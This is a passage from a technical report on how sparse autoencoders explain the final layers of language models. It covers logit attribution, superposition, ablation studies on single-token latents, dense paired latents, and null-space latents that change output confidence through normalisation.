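# Features in the final layers of language models: what sparse autoencoders explain of the output and what they leave unresolved

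## How the final layers produce a token, and what a sparse autoencoder does

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers that turn the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but they don't choose what each number represents, and most of the numbers have no obvious meaning.

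Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what those numbers represent and how they lead to the output. One of its main tools since 2023 is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that splits an activation into a few parts drawn from a large learned set. People can name many of these parts, such as text in Arabic script or an apostrophe about to be followed by "s". The parts never add up to the whole activation, and some of them respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. The last few layers are a good place to study how much what is left unexplained matters, and whether it contributes to false or incoherent text, because the activations there are only a short calculation away from the next token.

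### From the residual stream to a probability

Take a single position in the text, the last one, whose output will decide the next token. The model starts with a vector for the token at that position, its embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, this vector has 1,600 entries. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all layers communicate. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at one position. After L layers the stream is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out as

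h_L = h_0 + Σ (attention_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to L

where h_0 is the embedding. Because it is a sum, one can ask what any single layer added. Whatever a layer adds also stays there until some later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and Nanda's group saw hints that some neurons do just that.

After the last layer, a normalisation step brings the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix then multiplies it. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score, its logit, is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's row. Finally the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

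p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum, about 28.5, gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 103, 102 and 100 would give the same probabilities. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. A sampling program then picks a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next position.

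GPT-2's unembedding has 50,257 rows, each a vector with 1,600 entries. That many vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another in 1,600 dimensions, so any change to the final vector that raises one token's logit also shifts a great many others, mostly by small amounts. Some overlap at the output is due to the architecture, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Features, superposition and polysemanticity

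A feature is a property of the text, or of the coming output, that a model represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature has a fixed direction in activation space and that an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. They use a slightly circular definition, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, partly because it allows for features that no human understands. Barez and Wu's survey describes the linear picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as features that lie on curved surfaces rather than along a line.

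The individual coordinates of the residual stream are no better candidates for features than any other directions, since one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, and get the same output. The coordinates inside an MLP, called neurons, have a special status because the activation function acts on each of them separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

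The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, in which one active feature looks like a slight activation of others. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

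In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength causes interference of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.81, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31. This filtering works as long as few features are active at once. When several are active, their contributions add up, and one activation may fit several combinations of features.

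The residual stream of a large model is under this kind of pressure. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out. Superposition concerns how many features share a space, while polysemanticity concerns what a single unit responds to. A small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that a unit can be polysemantic without any superposition. Take four equally likely situations, A to D, of which exactly one holds at a time, each followed by its own token, and a model with one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right token in that case and otherwise splits its probability equally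 among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction can therefore favour a polysemantic unit because it predicts better. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, although most work on SAEs takes it as a starting point.

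### What the autoencoder computes

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to find the set. An SAE does this with an encoder, which estimates how strongly each direction is present, and a decoder, which adds the directions back up. In Bricken and Templeton's version, for an activation x,

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here the W's are matrices and the b's are constant offsets, all of them learned. Each entry of f is a latent. The matching column of W_d, written d_i for latent i, is that latent's decoder direction, and all the columns together form the dictionary. Bricken's group trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of just 512 neurons. Training looks for the weights that minimise, on average over a large body of text,

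‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

This penalty depends on how strongly each latent activates as well as whether it activates, so latents come out weaker than they should, an effect called shrinkage. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each activation. According to Barez and colleagues, published work commonly sets k between 32 and 150.

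The loss also has no term for the model's output. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the output can then serve as independent evidence that the latent is real. But it is a drawback for anyone who cares mainly about the output, because squared error treats a direction that strongly affects the logits the same as one that barely affects them.

The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. Researchers measure its size over a body of text with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared length of e divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. FVU has to be read alongside L0, the average number of latents active on a token, because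 one can nearly always lower the error by letting more latents be active, but the description then becomes too long for anyone to follow. An FVU of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variance lies outside the dictionary, but it doesn't measure how much of the *output* depends on that fifth. Researchers use other measures for that, such as loss recovered.

Late layers may be harder for sparse autoencoders than middle ones. In a table of common practice, Barez and colleagues list dictionaries 8 to 16 times the residual stream's dimension for late layers, compared with 4 to 8 times for middle layers, and remark that late activations "may be less sparse". If so, the method's assumption of sparsity holds least well near the output.

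### Reading a direction as a change in logits

The late layers can be translated into tokens. The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model had stopped there. Repeating this at each layer gives a ranking of tokens at each depth. Barez and Wu's survey gives the example of a twelve-layer model with the input A B C A B, where the token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and climb to first place by the end.

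The logit lens relies on intermediate layers storing information in a format the unembedding can decode, which they may not do. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a learned correction for each layer. The problem doesn't arise at the last layer, because the lens there is the model's own output step.

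In this report, the "final layers" are roughly the last tenth to the last quarter of a model's depth, or the last five to twelve layers of a 48-layer model. There is no sharp boundary, but the Jacobian lens, a newer method that decodes an activation by its average influence on later outputs, gives some support for putting one in this region. Barez and colleagues report that in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the decoded words were informative from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and beyond that they collapsed towards the token the model was about to produce.

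The same translation works for a single latent. Its direct effect on the logit of token t is

f_i × (d_i · u_t)

that is, its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with u_t, the token's row in the unembedding. With an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.5, the latent adds 2 to that token's logit. Suppose it does so for the leading token in the earlier example and leaves the other two alone. Without it the logits would be 1, 2 and 0 and the probabilities about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so a different token would lead.

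Removing a component to see what changes is called ablation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ablated a latent that is active on certain apostrophes in a small model. The logit for "s" fell the most, as expected if the latent helps the model complete words like "let's".

For an SAE on the final residual stream the direct effects add up. Normalisation aside, the logit of token t is

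u_t · b_d + Σ f_i (d_i · u_t) + u_t · e

The last term is needed because the model uses x, not x̂. Like the latents, the reconstruction error raises and lowers logits, but it has no label to describe what it represents.

Normalisation makes all this approximate. In its standard form, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The subtraction and the constants are the same for every input, so one can fold them into the unembedding. But the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so removing one latent changes the scale of everything that remains. The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, advises readers of its course notes to "lightly ignore" the step while building intuition, which is fair for many purposes. If one keeps the scale from the actual run,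 the sum of direct effects is exact for that input. It becomes an estimate when one uses it to predict the effect of an ablation or replaces the real scale with a typical one. For an SAE a few layers below the top, the formula also leaves out whatever the remaining layers do with the latent.

Bricken and colleagues mention two more ways in which d_i · u_t can overstate a latent's role. The latent's activation may be too small for the product to matter, or the latent may be active only where other features have already made the tokens in question very unlikely. They checked for both problems by ablation and found neither in their one-layer model. They also noticed that a typical latent has many small, apparently random weights on unrelated tokens. They guess that the model would perform better if these weights were zero, but that they can't be because other features share the space.

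### Two senses of "unresolved"

A sparse autoencoder can leave part of an activation unresolved either by omitting it from the reconstruction x̂, which leaves it as reconstruction error, or by including it in x̂ through a latent that has no single description.

Cunningham and colleagues score a latent's interpretability by having a language model write a description of it from text that activates it, then predict its activation on other text from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Of five latents in an early layer, the one with the highest score, 0.57, was described as the number 5 together with personal names and some nouns. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11. In the final layer, the latents as a group were barely more interpretable than the simpler baselines. Cunningham and colleagues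 offer two explanations without choosing between them. SAEs may work less well in late layers, or the scoring may underrate late latents because they are often easiest to explain by the tokens they promote, which the scoring model is not shown.

Neither kind of remainder shows by itself that the model is confused. A model confuses two things when its computation fails to keep them apart and the output suffers. An observer may lack a label for a feature simply because the model uses a stable category for which people have no word, a possibility that Barez and colleagues include in their definition of a concept. Overlap between features doesn't prove confusion either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that superposition requires only that the errors stay too small to damage the model's objective.

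*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that SAEs generally fail to recover a model's true features unless these are extremely sparse. One of its worked examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a failure lies in the SAE or in the activation itself. Two features point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, so only the difference, 0.2, survives in the activation. The SAE reports strengths of 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the activation with zero error, but they are not the true strengths. True strengths of 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation, so a later layer with only this vector to work from could not distinguish the two cases either.

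The other example has three features, 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE outputs 0.3 for the first and zero for the others, so its rebuilt vector doesn't match the original. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have rebuilt the vector exactly. The true strengths again can't be recovered from the activation, but it is still possible to tell from it that the second feature is stronger than the third. The SAE's encoder loses this information, though a later layer could still use it.

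Researchers explain the unresolved part of the final layers in different ways. The most optimistic view is that much of it is readable if one looks at the tokens a latent makes more likely instead of the text that activates it. Others find signals near the output that are not sparse features, such as dense latents, which are active on a large share of all tokens. A dictionary of rare features would not capture these signals well. Still others attribute much of the mixing to the autoencoder itself, because its size, sparsity setting and training loss determine how it divides activations into features, regardless of any divisions the model may have.

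## The view that late features can be read from the tokens they promote

Cunningham and colleagues found that final-layer latents scored barely better than simpler baselines when a language model had to describe them from the text that activates them. On the optimistic view, this is mainly a fault of the method of description. The last layers determine the prediction of the next token, and the same token can be right in contexts that have nothing else in common. For example, a latent that promotes a closing parenthesis might be active halfway through a function call, after a year of birth in an encyclopedia entry, and towards the end of an aside in a novel. Someone who sees only those passages will probably call the latent polysemantic, even though it raises the logit of ")" in all of them. If many late latents are like this, the tokens they promote would explain part of what looks unresolved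 near the output.

In the earlier example, a latent with an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.5 added 2 to a token's logit, which made that token the most likely. Adding 2 multiplies the token's odds, p/(1 − p), by e², or about 7.4, if the other logits don't change. The effect on the text depends on the token's initial probability. A token that starts at 0.001 rises only to about 0.007 and will still rarely appear. If a latent adds 2 to the logits of ten spellings of one word, the word becomes more likely, but the relative probabilities of the spellings stay the same.

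### Describing a latent by its effect

An output-centric description states what a latent does to the output. The method that takes less computation is to multiply the latent's decoder direction by the unembedding and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This requires no text, but it captures only the direct path to the output. The other method, called steering, is to hold the latent at a high value while the model generates text, and then describe how the text changes. Steering also captures what later layers do with the latent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes how Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the token list in 2025 to enrich explanations written by a language model.

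In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to eight of the 128 subnetworks in each layer. To label each latent they interpreted, they gave GPT-5.5 ten passages that activate it, the ten tokens it promotes most and the ten it suppresses most. Labels for output features follow a fixed pattern, such as "Say however" or "Don't Say period". Zhuo and colleagues remark that the contexts of output features are "often diffuse", which fits the optimistic view. But they make this remark when describing how GPT-5.5 should weigh its evidence, and they also tell it that deep layers tend to hold output features. They offer this hint as a tiebreaker and allow the answer "Uninterpretable", but labels produced with the hint still can't serve as independent evidence that late latents are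 output features.

The distinction between input and output features matters most to people who want to steer a model. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the decoder determines what it adds to the residual stream, which may be unrelated to what activates it. For example, a latent could be active on every mention of Paris while its decoder direction mainly affects which tokens the next layer attends to. The latent would detect Paris very well, but holding it at a high value wouldn't make the model write about Paris.

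Liu and Deng found many latents with strong effects on attention. In every test, removing one of these latents changed the attention pattern their analysis had linked to it by a median of at least 9 times as much as removing a comparable latent did. A list of the tokens a latent promotes would not show this effect. This omission matters less for latents closer to the output, because less attention remains for them to influence, and none remains after the last layer.

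### How many latents promote a coherent set of tokens

Every direction, even a random one, has ten tokens that it promotes most, so a token list is informative only if the tokens are related. Liu and Deng measure whether the top ten tokens have similar spellings, whether the model's embeddings of them are similar, and whether the effect is concentrated on a few tokens or spread over the top hundred. A latent passes if it clears a cutoff on all three measures. In layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model from Google, one passing latent promotes "freezer", "ice" and "coldest", and another promotes "your" in several languages. A third promotes "trusted" and "Trust" but also "distrust" and "mistrust", so even a coherent list may show the topic without showing which of two opposite meanings the text will express.

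In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents pass in the first layers, but the share rises steadily with depth and exceeds 50% in the last layer. Liu and Deng also compared each latent's encoder with the embeddings of input tokens. By that measure, the share was high at the start and almost zero after the first third of the model. Together, these results indicate that early latents in Llama tend to recognise tokens and late ones tend to predict them.

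The results for the two Gemma-2 models are harder to interpret. The share is high in the early layers, falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the end, averaging about a quarter. These models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so an early latent that represents the current word also appears to promote that word. Llama uses a separate matrix for each, which makes it the better test.

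The figure of 50% depends on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way up, which they offer as a rule of thumb. The rise with depth is less sensitive to this choice. When they moved the cutoffs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the ranking of layers hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.95. A larger language model, judging latents without access to their scores, also agreed closely with the classification, though this only confirms that the token lists look coherent.

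As a causal check, they removed 100 latents per layer that had passed the test, each on the prompt that activates it most. The logit of the latent's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For latents that failed the test but had a matching norm and were active at the same position, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.8 divides a token's odds by about 2, and a drop of 7.1 divides them by about 1,200. Because these figures come from each latent's strongest activation, removing a latent at an ordinary activation would change the logit less.

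Somewhat less than half of the latents in Llama's last layer fail the test, but a latent can fail and still be interpretable. For example, a latent that promotes every token with a given first letter follows a simple rule, but its top ten tokens could easily have unrelated meanings. Other failures may be latents that promote several unrelated words, and the count doesn't distinguish these from latents that follow a simple rule.

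The idea that the last layers narrow down to a few features is older than this work. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, estimated how many features were active at each layer of four small versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. Their measure adds up the strengths of all active features and divides by the typical strength of the strongest one, with a penalty for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. By this measure, activations were sparsest in the embedding layer, grew less sparse with depth, and became sparser again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that by this point a model only has to extract the key features for predicting the next token. This explanation is plausible for a model like GPT-2 but fits BERT less well, because BERT learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage.

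Newer evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues think late activations may be less sparse. But with the same number of active latents at each layer, the SAEs trained by Zhuo and colleagues left 25.1% of the variance unexplained at layer 30 and only 7.6% at layer 46, the second to last. These SAEs reconstruct what the expert subnetworks add to the residual stream, not the stream itself, so the results are only loosely comparable with those from other late-layer SAEs.

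### Deleting latents that stand for one token

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran a broader ablation study on the simplest latents, which respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". These latents are the easiest to interpret because one word describes both what activates them and what they promote, and anyone can check that word against the vocabulary. Among the single-token latents that the study identified from activation data, 89% promote the token they respond to more strongly than any other, compared with 12% of other latents. If reading latents by their tokens failed in these cases, it would probably fail on others too, but success here does not show that it works for latents with more varied triggers, such as the closing-parenthesis latent imagined earlier.

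The study covers 3.9 million latents in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. It groups the SAEs into three families: GemmaScope (together with an older set for GPT-2), LlamaScope, and a community-trained set called BatchTopK. For the ablations, Cho and colleagues looked for latents whose decoder direction lies unusually close to the embedding of one token. They ran each model on 4,096 short passages of web text, subtracted the latent's contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active, and recorded how far the token's logit fell. As controls, they did the same with other latents from the same SAE that had similar activation strengths.

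They tested 208 combinations of model, SAE family and layer. In 178 of them, the single-token latents caused a significantly larger drop than the controls, after correction for the number of tests. These combinations cover every model except GPT-2, which they tested at only one layer, where the result was also positive.

A statistically reliable drop can still be tiny. In six of the seven pairings of model and SAE family, the median drop was between about 0.002 and 0.03 logits, which lowers a token's odds by less than 3%. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.37. The averages are higher than the medians because a minority of latents have large effects. Deleting a latent changed its token's logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the latents for numbers and digits, but for only 13% of those for ordinary nouns.

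Depth affects where the damage falls. Deleting an early latent mainly disrupts the layers that follow, while deleting a late one acts on the output directly. Cho and colleagues give these averages for the first and last quarters of the layers in two Gemma models:

| Model and SAE family | Change in token's logit, early | Change in token's logit, late | Disruption of later layers, early | Disruption of later layers, late |
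|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 400 | 100 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the drop at the output is 13 to 30 times larger in the late layers than in the early ones. The contrast in the last two columns arises partly because the measure is a total over later layers. Both models have 26 layers, numbered from 0, so a latent in layer 3 has 22 layers after it and a latent in layer 22 has three.

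Llama-3.1-8B shows nearly the opposite trend. The average drop peaks at 1.83 logits in layer 1 and shrinks to 0.11 in layer 30. The last layer has only one qualifying latent, and deleting it had no effect. The search method may explain this, because Cho and colleagues compare decoder directions with the *input* embeddings, and Llama's unembedding is a different matrix. A late latent that promotes a token should point along that token's row in the unembedding, so this search would tend to miss it. That would fit with Liu and Deng's results for the same model, where they used the unembedding and found a large share of late token-promoting latents.

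In the Gemma models, the shared matrix causes the reverse problem. The search selects late latents that raise their token's logit almost by construction, so deleting one is almost certain to lower it. Cho and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by comparing single-token latents with others equally aligned to the token. The single-token latents still had the larger effect overall, although close matches were scarce.

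The controls have a further problem. Cho and colleagues measured them at the positions where the single-token latent was active, but a sparse latent chosen at random will often be inactive there, and deleting an inactive latent changes nothing. Liu and Deng avoided this by requiring both latents to be active at the same position. The Gemma results do support the view that the few layers left after a late deletion don't make up for the loss, so the direct effect is a reasonable guide to the actual effect.

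Cho and colleagues also examine whether a latent's effect depends on which SAE it came from. After each deletion, they used the logit lens to see how the token ranked at the same layer. With LlamaScope, the token stayed within twice its earlier rank for 96% to 98% of latents. With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, the share was 62% to 71%, apart from one case at 91%. They conclude that LlamaScope latents are locally redundant, meaning that others compensate for a missing one. But they tested Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model only with LlamaScope SAEs, so the difference could come from the models. The conclusion also fits poorly with the logit results, in which Llama-3.1-8B had by far the largest median drop.

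Comparisons within one model are more convincing. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, both GemmaScope and BatchTopK have a latent for "al", as in "et al." Deleting the GemmaScope latent lowers the token's logit by 0.38, which divides its odds by about 1.5. Deleting the BatchTopK latent lowers the logit by 2.72, which divides the odds by about 15. Across 627 pairs matched by token, in two Gemma models, deleting the BatchTopK latent moved the token 278 places down the ranking on average, compared with 196 for GemmaScope. Most of that gap comes from layers 0 to 18. In later layers the two families converge on average, although individual pairs such as the "al" latents can still differ.

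The activation function doesn't seem to account for the difference. GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, whereas BatchTopK keeps only a limited number of the largest activations. When Cho and colleagues compared JumpReLU with ordinary top-k SAEs of the same size at one early layer, the JumpReLU latents had the larger effect, the reverse of the earlier result. Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training recipe explain the difference.

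The average drop also depends on how many latents can be active at once. In top-k SAEs at that layer, raising this number from 25 to 100 reduced the drop from 0.152 to 0.036 logits, presumably because the effect was spread over more latents. A token list can therefore correctly identify which token a latent promotes, even though the size of the effect depends on the SAE.

### Late latents with known triggers and unclear effects

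*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of latents at five depths of Gemma-2-9B, and its results complicate the optimistic view that late features can be read from the tokens they promote. The descriptions are written by a language model, also called SAEExplainer, from each latent's decoder direction. Each description gets an input score and an output score. For the input score, another model uses the description to write five texts that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the latent more on average. For the output score, the target model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", once with the latent held high and twice with a random latent held high instead. A judge then picks the set of texts that matches the description, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

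Both scores peaked at 30% of the model's depth and dipped at 50%. At 90% (layer 37), the input score was still above 80%, but the output score was the lowest of the five depths. This decline may not occur in every model, since in Llama-3.1-8B the output score was 76% at layer 15 and 77% at layer 25, about three-quarters of the way through the model.

The high input score counts against the claim that late latents look obscure from the text that activates them, because the explainer described their triggers quite well at this depth. The test is lenient, since a vague description passes as long as texts written from it activate the latent more than neutral texts do. Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter measure, which required predicted activations to correlate with real ones, so both findings can be true. Still, the case for output-centric descriptions can't rest on the idea that late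 triggers are impossible to describe.

The low output score could mean that the effects of late latents are hard to put into words. It could also come from how He and colleagues trained the explainer. They first trained it to imitate descriptions based on activating text, then rewarded it for descriptions that led to texts with high activations. Neither stage rewarded it for predicting a latent's effect on the output. On layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first round of reward training raised the input score by about 20 points and the output score by only 5.

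In another test, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B, He and colleagues selected the training examples from a larger pool of candidate descriptions, and the output score fell as the pool grew. They acknowledge that optimising for the strongest activation comes at the expense of a latent's broader meaning. An explainer trained on promoted tokens might do much better at layer 37, and the output-centric view implies that it should, but they didn't train one.

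## Signals near the output that are not sparse features

SAEs assume that features are sparse, which is reasonable for a feature such as a mention of Paris, since most text doesn't mention Paris. But some quantities matter at every position, such as the length of the current sentence so far or how certain the next token is. If a model stores such a quantity along one direction of the residual stream, that direction carries information at every token.

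An SAE is poorly suited to such a direction. A latent for it would be active nearly all the time and use up one of the few active latents available for each token. Sparsity also no longer helps identify the right directions. Suppose a model stores two numbers, a and b, along perpendicular directions, and neither is ever zero. A dictionary with one direction for a and one for b would reconstruct the activation, but so would a dictionary with directions for a + b and a − b, with the same number of active latents. Each latent in the second dictionary would respond to a mixture of a and b, although the model stores them separately.

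SAEs learn dense latents, usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers regard them as a defect and have added penalties to the training loss to remove them. The best evidence that they reflect something in the model comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which studied the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

### Retraining without the dense directions

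Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after layer 25, the last layer, and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. They zeroed the part of every activation lying in that subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, though it should have learned a fresh set if they were merely a by-product of training. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the SAE trained on those activations still had many dense latents. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents also levelled off early in training, so longer training doesn't remove them.

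This is good evidence that the cause lies in the activations, but weaker evidence that each dense latent stands for something the model uses. If many sparse features were concentrated in the same few directions, an SAE might cover them with dense latents, and removing those directions would also make the dense latents disappear.

The dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so one latent can represent only half of a line, and a quantity that takes both positive and negative values needs two. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i the score

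s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

where e and d are encoder and decoder directions and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Two latents with both cosines at −0.95 score 0.90. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Two near-duplicates would score just as high, but the highest scores all came from opposites. The pattern also appears in GPT-2 and in SAEs with a different activation function.

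Someone who labels the two halves of a pair separately may end up with two obscure descriptions of one simple quantity. But they can't tell from the geometry what the quantity is, or whether there is one. In most layers, one pair lies close to the direction along which activations vary most, as expected of any method that minimises squared error. This pair has no obvious interpretation.

### What changes in the last two layers

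The share of dense latents hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues also compared the dense subspaces of every pair of layers, using only latents active on more than 20% of tokens. They measured the median principal angle, which is near 0 degrees when two subspaces largely coincide and near 90 when they have little in common. Layers 0 to 4 share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, but the last few layers are at large angles to all earlier layers.

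The types of dense latent also vary by layer. Many in the early layers track a token's position within its sentence or paragraph. Some in the middle layers seem to follow the current topic of the text, and steering with them brings up different subjects in different documents. First-letter latents and null-space latents appear just before the output.

### First-letter latents

Some latents do promote tokens with a given first letter, like the hypothetical one in the previous section. Sun and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that each latent raises most and the 100 it lowers most. At layer 25, they found 114 latents for which at least 90 tokens in at least one of these lists begin with the same character. One latent for R has "RI", "rb" and "getR" among its top tokens, and 98 of its top 100 begin with R, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

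Of the 114 latents, 21 are dense, a fifth of all dense latents at that layer. The others are narrower. One for words beginning with "br" is active on 0.6% of tokens, compared with 16% for the R latent. Sun and colleagues attribute the range to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one broad feature into several specific ones. Because most first-letter latents are sparse, they only partly support the claim that the final layers are dense by nature, but high-density ones appear only at the last layer.

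The label "R" is also incomplete. English words begin with R much less than 16% of the time, so the latent must often be active when the next token starts with another letter. It may reflect weak evidence for an R word among several candidates, but we can't confirm that from a list of promoted tokens.

### Null-space latents and the scale of the logits

A list of promoted tokens does not help explain the other late class. Equal steps along different directions of the residual stream can change the logits by very different amounts, depending on how much the unembedding matrix stretches each direction. The matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, called singular directions, each with a singular value that measures this stretch. A unit step along a direction with singular value 10 moves the vector of logits by 10 units, while the same step along a direction with singular value 0.01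 moves it by 0.01. The directions with the smallest singular values are close to a null space, which is a set of directions that the matrix maps to zero.

Sun and colleagues looked for latents whose encoder directions lie partly within the last ten singular directions. About 0.4% of the latents at layer 25, or roughly 65, qualify. Three-quarters of these are dense, making up 40% of the dense latents at that layer. The text that activates them shows no clear pattern. They mostly promote tokens that were rare in the model's training data, as one might expect when none of the dot products with the unembedding is large.

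They can still change the output, because the final normalisation divides the whole vector by its size. Split the final vector into a part s that the unembedding reads and a perpendicular part n in the null space. Gemma uses RMSNorm, a form of normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. With its learned constants folded into u_t, the logit of token t is

z_t = √d × (u_t · s) / √(‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

where d is the number of dimensions. The null-space part adds nothing to the numerator but increases the denominator, so every logit shrinks by the same factor.

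The logits 3, 2 and 0 from the first section give probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If s has length 10, n is zero, and a latent adds a null-space vector of length 17.3, the total length doubles to √(100 + 300), or 20. The logits halve to 1.5, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The tokens keep their order, but the model is less confident. Entropy, −Σ p_t ln p_t, is the usual measure of this, and it rises from 0.71 to 0.95.

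To test whether null-space latents affect entropy, Sun and colleagues took one latent from each pair, set the residual stream's component along its decoder direction to a constant, and measured how the entropy changed. They compared the results with those for 50 randomly chosen latents. Some null-space latents had much larger effects than the random ones. Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and the combined activation of its pair closely followed the output entropy. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy.

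That result shows that the pair affects confidence, but not how it does so. The latents could act through the scale or directly, by raising some logits and lowering others. To distinguish these possibilities, Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the normalisation's divisor frozen at its value from the original run. In the example above, removing the null-space vector would then leave the logits at 1.5, 1 and 0, because n contributes nothing to the numerator and the divisor is fixed. Removing a latent that promotes particular tokens would still change the logits. In the experiment, freezing the divisor made the change in entropy much smaller, so most of the pair's effect goes through the scale.

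### Where the null-space mechanism comes from

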